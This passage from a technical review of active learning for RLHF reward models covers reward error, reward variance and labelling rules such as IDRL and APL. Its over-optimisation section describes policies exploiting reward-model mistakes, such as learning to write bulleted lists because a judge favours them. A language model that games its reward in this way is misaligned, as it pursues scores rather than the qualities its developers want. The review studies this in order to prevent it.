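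The size of the difference depends on $\beta$. In this example, fixing A and B adds $e^{2/\beta}$ times as much reward as fixing C and D, a factor of about 7.4 when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, fixing A and B adds almost a full point of reward, while fixing C and D adds about two billionths of a point. With $\beta = 10$, the policy barely moves away from the reference model, and fixing A and B adds only 22% more reward than fixing C and D.

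An error on a bad response does harm when it makes the trained policy write that response. Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D, the worst response, a 4 instead of a 0. A policy trained on the true reward would write D only 3.2% of the time. The policy trained on the faulty scores writes it 64.4% of the time, and its expected reward falls to 0.92. If the reward model instead scores D at −4, an error of the same size, $J$ falls by only 0.03.

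### How reward error turns into lost policy value

Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $\hat\pi$ its optimal policy and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy for the true reward. As the derivation of DPO showed, any policy falls short of the best achievable $J$ by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Writing $\delta(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ for the reward error on a fixed prompt, this gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\delta).$$

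The approximation holds when the errors are small compared with $\beta$. It uses the variance of the error because a constant error doesn't change the policy. The variance is over responses drawn from $\pi^*$, so an error on a response that $\pi^*$ rarely produces contributes little. In the four-response example, the formula predicts a loss of 0.36 from reversing A and B (the exact loss is 0.41) and 0.06 from reversing C and D (the exact loss is 0.055).

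When the reward is linear in known features, with weight error $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$, the loss becomes a quadratic form:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\, \Delta^\top \Sigma\, \Delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features over responses from $\pi^*$, averaged over prompts. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, prove the corresponding result for policies trained with DPO, using the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters in place of the features.

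The formula also shows how much a label helps the policy. After labelling, the remaining uncertainty about the weights is roughly $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the information matrix that APO uses, so the expected loss is about $\frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})$, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. D-optimality uses only $H$, not $\Sigma$. In the earlier example, $H$ has 26 and 1 on its diagonal, and APO would next label a pair that differs only in the second feature. Suppose the responses $\pi^*$ generates vary a lot in the first feature, with variance 1, and hardly at all in the second, with variance 0.0001. Labelling another nearly even pair that differs in the first feature would then reduce the trace about 18 times as much as labelling the pair APO would choose.

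The quadratic formula breaks down for large errors. For the overrated D it predicts a loss of 0.25, when the true loss is 1.58. A looser bound does not need small errors:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_y \big(\pi^*(y) - \hat\pi(y)\big)\big(r^*(y) - \hat r(y)\big).$$

The bound holds because $\hat\pi$ is already the best policy under $\hat r$, so switching to $\pi^*$ can bring a gain only where the two rewards differ. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the same kind of bound for a variant that takes the KL divergence in the other direction. An error adds to the bound only if the two policies give the response different probabilities. For the overrated response D, those probabilities are 3.2% and 64.4%, and the bound is 2.45.

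### A rule that still targets reward error

Zhao and Jun's criterion is closer to the decisions a policy makes than the designs they criticise, but it counts every pair in the pool, whether or not a trained policy would produce either response. In the four-response example, both mistakes involve a true reward difference of 1, and the criterion does not make A and B more important than C and D.

Their main theorem concerns the number of labels needed to get every pair right with high probability. Its leading term is proportional to

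$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ describes how the labels are spread over the pairs and $H_\lambda$ is the resulting information matrix. The denominator makes pairs with small reward differences expensive. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for every method with the same guarantee. When reward differences are bounded, their leading term matches it up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the bound. The guarantee has a practical cost, since the algorithm finishes by collecting a second set of labels for all the pairs it selected. The confidence interval it relies on isn't valid for labels that influenced the selection.

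They also propose a simpler greedy rule without this guarantee. It labels the pair with the largest value of $D(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|$, the half-width of the confidence interval minus the size of the estimated reward difference. This value becomes negative once the interval excludes zero, and the rule then selects other pairs.

To compare the greedy rule with APO, they analyse a problem with $d$ unrelated pairs. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference $\epsilon$. APO spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ of them, while the greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, APO needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a large reduction if the goal is to identify every winner, but it is less impressive for the policy, because about half of the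 200 labels go to a single pair on which the wrong choice lowers the reward by 0.1 points.

Zhao and Jun object that the suboptimality gap ignores the order of the responses below the best one. This objection is stronger when $\beta$ is large, because the policy then writes all of the responses fairly often. The order also matters if developers want to reuse the reward model with a policy that writes quite different responses.

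Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, so their experiments don't settle the matter. They found gains in accuracy and best-of-N using a linear reward model on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, and some of the confidence intervals in the best-of-N test included zero. They say that how a reward model's performance affects the final language model is still an open question, and they suggest designing a criterion for the overall goal of RLHF as future work.

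### Choosing queries that separate good policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already proposed such criteria for robots and simulated agents. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a robot that collects food on a grid. The robot can make only four moves and doesn't know which foods its owner likes, but it can ask for ratings. Four foods are within reach, and two routes could plausibly be the best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings of those two foods cannot affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two queries instead of four.

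Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) turns this into an acquisition rule. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it after every answer. To find candidate policies, it draws a reward function from this distribution, trains a policy on it, and repeats. Let $G(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward, which is uncertain because the reward is. IDRL then chooses a query in two steps:

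1. Find the two candidate policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with the most uncertain difference in reward, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$.
2. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about this difference.

Both steps have exact formulas if the reward model is a Gaussian process and the answers are linear in the rewards with normal noise. A Gaussian process represents uncertainty about all rewards as one joint normal distribution. The first step picks the pair of policies with the largest variance in $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, and the second picks the query that leaves the smallest variance in that difference.

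Applied to the four responses, the rule would choose the useful correction. Suppose the reward model can't tell whether the true rewards are 3, 2, 1, 0 or 2, 3, 0, 1, and take the optimal policy for each as a candidate. The difference between their expected rewards is

$$0.407\,(r_A - r_B) + 0.055\,(r_C - r_D).$$

If the two reward differences are equally uncertain and independent, the first accounts for 98% of the variance, so IDRL would choose the question about A and B. A rule for reducing total uncertainty about the reward would rank the two questions equally.

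Lindner and colleagues report IDRL's largest advantage on two tasks in which a simulated robot must move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rates short clips of behaviour. They measured regret, the reward lost relative to a policy trained on the true reward. After 20 queries, IDRL's regret was 2.4 for a swimming robot and 2.2 for a four-legged one. Choosing queries at random gave 11.8 and 15. Choosing the queries that revealed the most about the reward gave 13.3 and 17.2, which is no better than random and apparently a little worse. IDRL's policy was much better even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL first selected clips near the starting position, then clips further along the corridor as the policy learned to move further, while the other rules kept selecting clips from the whole corridor.

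The results elsewhere are less clear. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing queries for their information about the reward. Lindner and colleagues built a neural-network version that learns from comparisons of clips and tested it on eight standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. It learned faster on average, but did worse than random selection on a few tasks. They suspect that much of the variation came from the pool of candidate queries rather than the rule for choosing among them.

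IDRL also takes much more computation, because it has to train the candidate policies. On the swimming task it ran for about 40 hours, while the simpler rules took two to three. Computing the candidates only once, at the start, cut this to about 20 hours and raised the regret to 7.6, still lower than any other method's. The neural-network version kept three extra policies and took about four times as long as the other methods.

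A rule can also take policies into account and still pick unhelpful queries. Lindner and colleagues compare IDRL with an earlier rule, expected policy divergence, which picks the query likely to change the current policy the most. IDRL found better policies on the grid tasks. A query can change the policy a lot even when the old and new policies earn nearly the same reward, whereas IDRL uses the difference in reward to pick queries.

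### Asking about the policy's own behaviour

A simpler way to reduce target mismatch is to label only comparisons of behaviour that the policy currently produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that store an agent's past behaviour and choose comparisons from the store. In a simple navigation task with eight labels, random selection and selection by ensemble disagreement mostly picked behaviour that the current policy was unlikely to produce. The labels may have improved the reward model overall, but they provided little information about the agent's next steps. Restricting the comparisons to recent behaviour led to much faster learning.

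They repeated the test on three simulated walking and running tasks, changing only where PEBBLE, an existing method, gets its comparisons. The selected behaviour was much more likely under the current policy, and performance improved considerably. Their full method, QPA, usually picks comparisons at random from the ten most recent runs and uses a single reward model. On one walking task with 100 labels, QPA scored 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for training on the true reward. But QPA also changes how the agent reuses past experience and adds data augmentation, so selection explains only part of its gain over PEBBLE.

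This approach can be slow to correct the score of a good response that the reward model underrates. Suppose that, of the four responses, the reward model scores A, the best, at −1 instead of 3 and scores the other three correctly. The optimal policy for these scores writes A only 3.2% of the time and has an expected reward of 1.62. If the developers label pairs drawn from this policy, about 6% of the pairs will include A, so the error could last a long time. Overrating is easier to correct, because the policy starts writing the overrated response and annotators then see it. IDRL can avoid the problem with A if the reward model is uncertain enough about A's score, because some of the candidate policies will then write A often.

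Hu and colleagues tested whether such exploration would help. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from all the stored past behaviour. But old behaviour mostly comes from worse policies, and searching it at random is a poor way to find good responses that the reward model underrates. Their result is therefore evidence against unfocused exploration, but it provides little evidence about targeted exploration.

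### Applying this to language models

Hu and colleagues note that the misalignment they describe does not arise in methods that always query fresh responses from the current policy. An active learning loop that regenerates responses every round, like the online pipeline of Asghari and colleagues, therefore reduces this misalignment before its acquisition rule chooses what to label.

IDRL is harder to apply to language models because each candidate policy would be a separately trained model, and Lindner and colleagues tested nothing on that scale. Double Thompson sampling is a rough substitute that doesn't require training these policies, because the response each ensemble member scores highest shows what a greedy policy for that member's reward would write. But Melikidze and colleagues found that rules of this family often compared two strong answers and did worse than random selection, which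 they attribute to the weaker training signal from such pairs.

None of these methods requires developers to give up the reward model. Lindner and colleagues argue for keeping it because policies learned directly from feedback tend to generalise poorly to new environments and make it hard to combine different kinds of feedback. They concede that IDRL may not produce the best reward model for use elsewhere, since it learns only what one environment requires. Developers who want a good policy for a known set of prompts can accept that limitation and reduce target mismatch by changing the acquisition rule. To justify replacing the two-stage pipeline with DPO, Lin and colleagues need evidence of transfer loss, or evidence that using the implicit reward is a better way to find the errors that matter.

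## Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

The formulas for target mismatch assumed that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for whatever reward model it receives. In practice it often falls short. Suppose new labels replace a reward model $\hat r_1$ with a better one, $\hat r_2$. Let $\hat\pi_1$ and $\hat\pi_2$ be the optimal policies for the two reward models, and let $\tilde\pi_1$ and $\tilde\pi_2$ be the policies that reinforcement learning actually produces. The transfer loss is

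$$\big[J(\hat\pi_2)-J(\hat\pi_1)\big] - \big[J(\tilde\pi_2)-J(\tilde\pi_1)\big].$$

If the new labels could raise the policy value by 0.41, as correcting A and B did in the four-response example, but the trained policy gains only 0.10, the transfer loss is 0.31. An optimiser that falls equally short with both reward models causes no transfer loss, so evidence that PPO is imperfect is not enough to support Lin and colleagues' objection. The loss can be negative if the new labels also make the reward easier to learn from.

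Nobody can compute $\hat\pi$ for a language model, so experimenters can't measure transfer loss exactly. Best-of-N, which involves no training, is a rough substitute for the perfect optimiser.

### When the scores are too close together

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. They sample responses from the policy, then make the responses that score above average more likely and the others less likely. For a fixed prompt, the gradient of the expected score is

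$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\hat r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. If the responses that the policy writes all have nearly the same score, every weight $\hat r(y)-\bar r$ is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start, because the policy begins as the reference model, where the penalty is at its minimum and has no gradient.

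*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem through reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no reward variance.

Suppose two reward models both rank response A above B and B above C. The first scores them 1, 0 and −1, and the second scores them 1, 0.99 and −1. The starting policy writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. The gap between A and B is 1 under the first model and 0.01 under the second, so the second gives a gradient 100 times smaller. Without a KL penalty, raising the probability of A from 50% to 90% takes 100 times as many small steps with the second model.

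Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training in general. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. They also show that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. In the example, the variance is 10,000 times smaller under the second model, so the theorem's minimum time is about 22 times longer.

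Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would restore the gap between A and B. But C would then score almost 200 points below them, so any sample of C would cause a huge update to the policy. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, and in preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards did not change the pattern of results.

Some of the harm in this example would remain with a perfect optimiser. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy almost always writes A under the first model, but only about 52% of the time under the second. If the true reward difference is 1, the second model also predicts the labels badly, because it gives A about a 50% chance of being chosen when annotators choose it 73% of the time. This mistake doesn't lower accuracy, but it does raise the reward-model loss. An acquisition rule that lowers the loss on responses the policy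 writes should therefore widen the second model's reward gap and speed up learning.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes learning fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than everything else, so the policy quickly moves towards that response. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable parameter for every response. Best-of-N, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. The gains that Shen and colleagues and Zhao and Jun found with best-of-N might therefore shrink under a policy-gradient method.

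### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of response pairs that came from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses written by other models. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

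| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

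The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

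These correlations come from only six reward models, including the one designed to combine perfect accuracy with little variance. The other five rank in the same order by accuracy on the policy's own responses as by reward variance, but in mostly the reverse order by accuracy on UltraFeedback. So if an acquisition rule improves accuracy only on a fixed set of other models' responses, that gain could easily be lost during reinforcement learning. Labelling the policy's own responses, as Hu and colleagues did for simulated robots, doubled the reward variance and improved accuracy on the responses the policy was likely to write.

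At a given level of true reward, accurate reward models also usually produced policies with a lower KL divergence from the starting policy, which is an advantage when policies are measured by $J$ rather than by average reward.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates a weak policy's good and bad answers may give a stronger policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gain in the reward being optimized, but it was too inaccurate to produce a matching gain in true reward. Labels that produce a good reward model for one policy may therefore be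 a poor choice for another.

### When a correct score slows learning

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that a policy can also learn slowly from the true reward. With exact gradients, no KL penalty and unrelated responses, the logit of a response $y$ (its log-probability before normalization) changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of $y$ and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The logit of a rare response therefore changes more slowly than that of a common response with the same reward.

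Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other responses have a reward of −1. At first, the mediocre response's logit grows about 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and the gradient almost vanishes, which delays the move to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best response's starting probability approaches zero. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best response, so a label that corrected this error would slow training.

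They found a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response. If the policy started much better at one constraint than the other, giving half the reward for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. The effect did not appear in every such case, but it shows that a more informative reward can train a worse policy.

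### Over-optimisation

A policy can also learn its reward model's mistakes. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that the reward model overrates. The learned reward then keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a simple case in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise. Both have normal distributions centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. Among responses with a particular learned reward, the average true reward is only a fraction

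$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

of the learned one, because selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. In this model, accuracy equals $1-\arccos(\sqrt d)/\pi$. At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of the apparent gain is real. At 75% accuracy half of it is real, and at 90% about nine tenths.

Independent noise in a reward model makes the true reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of samples in best-of-N, some pairs of true and learned rewards roughly followed this pattern. In other pairs, the true reward declined noticeably, even though the reward models had similar accuracy. Real reward models probably make errors that favour particular kinds of responses, and a policy can learn to produce those responses.

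In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-8B policy under two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and RRM-32B scored 88.5. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, but the policy's performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

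Lai and colleagues suggest that RRM-32B chose the right response for a bad reason more often than Qwen3-14B did. For example, when a user is upset, a judge may correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. The policy can then learn to write lists instead of sympathetic replies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rated the reasons unsound in 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. Two reward models are too few to establish the cause, but the explanation matters for active learning because a preference label records which response people chose but not why. To correct an error like the one in the example, annotators need to compare good responses that lack lists with bad responses that have them.

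Over-optimisation can occur even when the optimiser works correctly, as the overrated response D showed in the four-response example, and a weak optimiser may prevent it. Suppose the starting policy writes a bad response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes this response 99.8% of the time, but a short training run would probably never sample it. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to sufficiently rare responses have little effect over a limited training time. Correcting such an error would greatly improve the optimal policy but barely improve the trained one. This counts as a large transfer loss by the definition above, although the developers have lost only the money they spent on the label.

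### Early evidence on accuracy and policy performance

In 2024, several teams tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies. Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by flipping different shares of the training labels. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they divided the gain in true reward from training a policy on the learned reward by the gain from training on the true reward directly.

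Across these combinations, the rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, although 0.61 is a substantial correlation. Policies trained on similarly accurate reward models still differed a good deal. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middle-ranked one. This fits the four-response example, in which the order of the best responses mattered most.

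Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, concluded that moderately accurate reward models train the best policies. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, with accuracies from 44% to 77% depending partly on how long they had trained. For all three qualities, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy.

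However, other reward models graded these policies, and their accuracy was only 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. This was hardly better than the 69%, 77% and 70% reached by the most accurate reward models in the experiment. The experiment also used only one dataset and one reward-model architecture. Low reward variance doesn't fully explain the result, because the most successful factuality model gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one. The study gives good reason to doubt that accuracy is enough, but little evidence that moderate accuracy is best in general.

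### How well RewardBench 2 predicts PPO results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most of it, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. To test best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model without preference training. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N performance on other tasks was 0.87.

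They then used PPO to train the same language model with 17 of the reward models. The last two columns of the table are averages over different sets of tasks, so their values can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, higher scores | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
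| Tulu-based, matching prompts, low scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy scored 54.1 before training and 38.0 after PPO with the worst reward model, so the benchmark does identify reward models that are too poor to use. Above a benchmark score of about 50, higher scores no longer led to better policies. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.25, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models. DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3, about the same as PPO with a decent reward model.

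The Llama-based reward models show most clearly that an advantage can be lost during reinforcement learning. They gave the best results of all 17 reward models in best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the policy under PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the model each reward model was built from and the policy it trained. They recommend that developers apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model. They also report the best checkpoint for each reward model across a range of settings, which hides over-optimisation that sets in later.

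Later results are mixed. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that accuracy correlated only weakly with the gain in true reward (below 0.4), and sometimes negatively. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since training rarely makes such responses more likely. This version usually predicted the gain better, but still weakly. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the largest reward model gave the best chat results, but a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always mean a better policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly encouraged longer answers, while one with 72 billion parameters kept their length much more stable.

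Benchmarks that match the intended use may predict policy performance better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 reward models by the policies trained with them. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while scores on the paper's new benchmark for cultural awareness explained more than 60%. An independent test would be more convincing, since this comparison comes from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Still, the result suggests that some apparent transfer loss comes from measuring accuracy on the wrong prompts and responses.

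### How much of the loss developers can recover

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, more accurate reward models usually trained better policies. Improving a reward model may help the policy most when labels are scarce, since Malik and colleagues found that PPO results rose steeply as weak reward models improved, then levelled off. That would favour active learning, which is most useful when the labelling budget is small. However, Malik and colleagues produced particularly bad reward models by deliberately flipping labels, and a reward model trained on a few correct labels may behave differently.

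A flat objective slows learning, but the best policy can still be reached, so developers can partly compensate with more computation. They can train for longer, which increases the risk of over-optimisation, or sample more responses per prompt to reduce noise in the gradient. Razin and colleagues also suggest training reward models to separate good and bad responses by a larger margin. Natural policy gradient would in theory solve the problem of flat objectives, but it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the language model has parameters. Razin and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated form of reward scaling would work better than simple multiplication.

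These studies vary the reward model without varying the acquisition rule. Wen and colleagues flip labels, Chen and colleagues vary training length, and Malik and colleagues change the base model, training settings and data mixture. Razin and colleagues come closest to active learning by varying the share of labels on the policy's own responses, but they do not test a rule for choosing individual pairs. Das and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both varied the acquisition rule before reinforcement learning and got better policies, but neither experiment shows how much of the possible gain was lost.

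To estimate that loss, researchers could train reward models on labels from two acquisition rules with the same budget, then compare them under both best-of-N and PPO. They could stop each PPO run when its KL divergence from the reference model matches that of best-of-N, which is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for 16 samples. If the better rule's advantage were consistently smaller under PPO, the difference would be a rough measure of transfer loss. To justify choosing labels through DPO, Lin and colleagues would also need to show that DPO loses less of the advantage.

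## Choosing labels by the reward implicit in the policy

In DPO, every label changes the policy directly, so an acquisition rule can estimate that change without involving a separate reward model. For one labelled pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

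The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the pair's weight, which is high when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. The bracket is the gradient difference, which gives the direction in which the label pushes the policy's parameters. Muldrew and colleagues base their acquisition rule on the weight, while Lin and colleagues base ActiveDPO on the gradient difference. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a simplified gradient difference with the predicted probability of each label.

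### Active Preference Learning

Muldrew and colleagues call their method Active Preference Learning (APL). In its full form, it first keeps the prompts on which the policy's output has the highest entropy. It then scores each pair of responses by

$$\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|$$

and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the annotator. They call this score preference certainty, because a large difference in implicit reward means a predicted preference close to 0 or 1.

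Muldrew and colleagues argue that labels are worth paying for even on pairs whose winner already looks clear, because of how the DPO gradient weights pairs. If the label contradicts a confident prediction, the pair gets a weight near 1, and training on it corrects a serious mistake. Such mistakes should be common early in training.

For this argument to work on average, the mistakes would have to be very common. Suppose the difference in implicit reward has size $\Delta$ and the label contradicts the predicted ranking with probability $q$. The pair's average weight is

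$$q\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The average weight is always 0.5 at $\Delta = 0$. At $\Delta = 3$ it is 0.14 if one prediction in ten is wrong, 0.5 if half are wrong, and 0.68 if seven in ten are wrong. So a pair with a large difference has a higher average weight than a near-tie only if the implicit reward is wrong on such pairs more than half the time. The rule does produce more extreme weights. If half the predictions are wrong at $\Delta = 3$, half the labels get a weight of 0.95 and the rest get 0.05.

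Muldrew and colleagues checked which pairs the rule selected. Random selection gave pairs spread fairly evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, whereas preference certainty found many pairs that the implicit reward had ranked confidently but wrongly. This confirms that the rule finds large mistakes, but the rule also selects pairs that were ranked confidently and correctly, and the policy learns very little from those labels.

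The training procedure weakens the argument further. APL restarts from the original weights in every round, so the policy and the reference model are identical at the start. Every implicit reward is then zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however wrong the previous round's policy was about it. Training on the older labels may bring the mistake back and so give the new label more weight, but this effect is indirect. Muldrew and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the previous weights and takes one gradient step on each new batch. The argument applies directly to that version, and preference certainty clearly beat random selection on film reviews, though with only three random seeds.

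For the same reason, preference certainty cannot rank the pairs in the first round. All the implicit rewards are zero, so every pair gets the same score.

### How APL did in 2024

The main experiments used two small models. GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, completed film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and Pythia, with 805 million, summarised Reddit posts from the TLDR dataset. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. It compared each policy's IMDB reviews with those of the starting model, and the TLDR summaries with human-written ones. The table gives average win rates over nine random seeds.

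| Dataset | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Preference certainty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| IMDB | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| TLDR | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TLDR | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TLDR | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
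| TLDR | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Preference certainty's largest gain over random selection was on IMDB with 256 labels, where it scored 0.82 against 0.76, a difference of more than six standard errors. On TLDR with 512 labels, it scored 0.60 against 0.56, a difference of less than three standard errors. Preference certainty with 512 IMDB labels nearly matched random selection with 768, and with 384 TLDR labels it did slightly better than random selection with 512. After 128 labels, the selection rules performed about equally, as expected if the first round has no implicit rewards to rank.

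Choosing prompts by entropy added little. Combining it with preference certainty helped on IMDB with the two larger budgets but made no consistent difference on TLDR, and estimating entropy takes extra samples. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend using preference certainty alone.

These labels may also have helped for another reason. Once the implicit reward is roughly right, two responses with very different implicit rewards probably also differ a lot in true reward. The annotator then seldom mislabels the pair, and DPO learns from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the one about confident mistakes. The benefit of correcting those mistakes should fade as the implicit reward improves, while the benefit of clear contrasts could last.

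### An optimal design for DPO

Kveton and colleagues start from the statistics of logistic regression. They assume that the policy is log-linear, which means that

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto e^{\phi(x,y)^\top\theta}.$$

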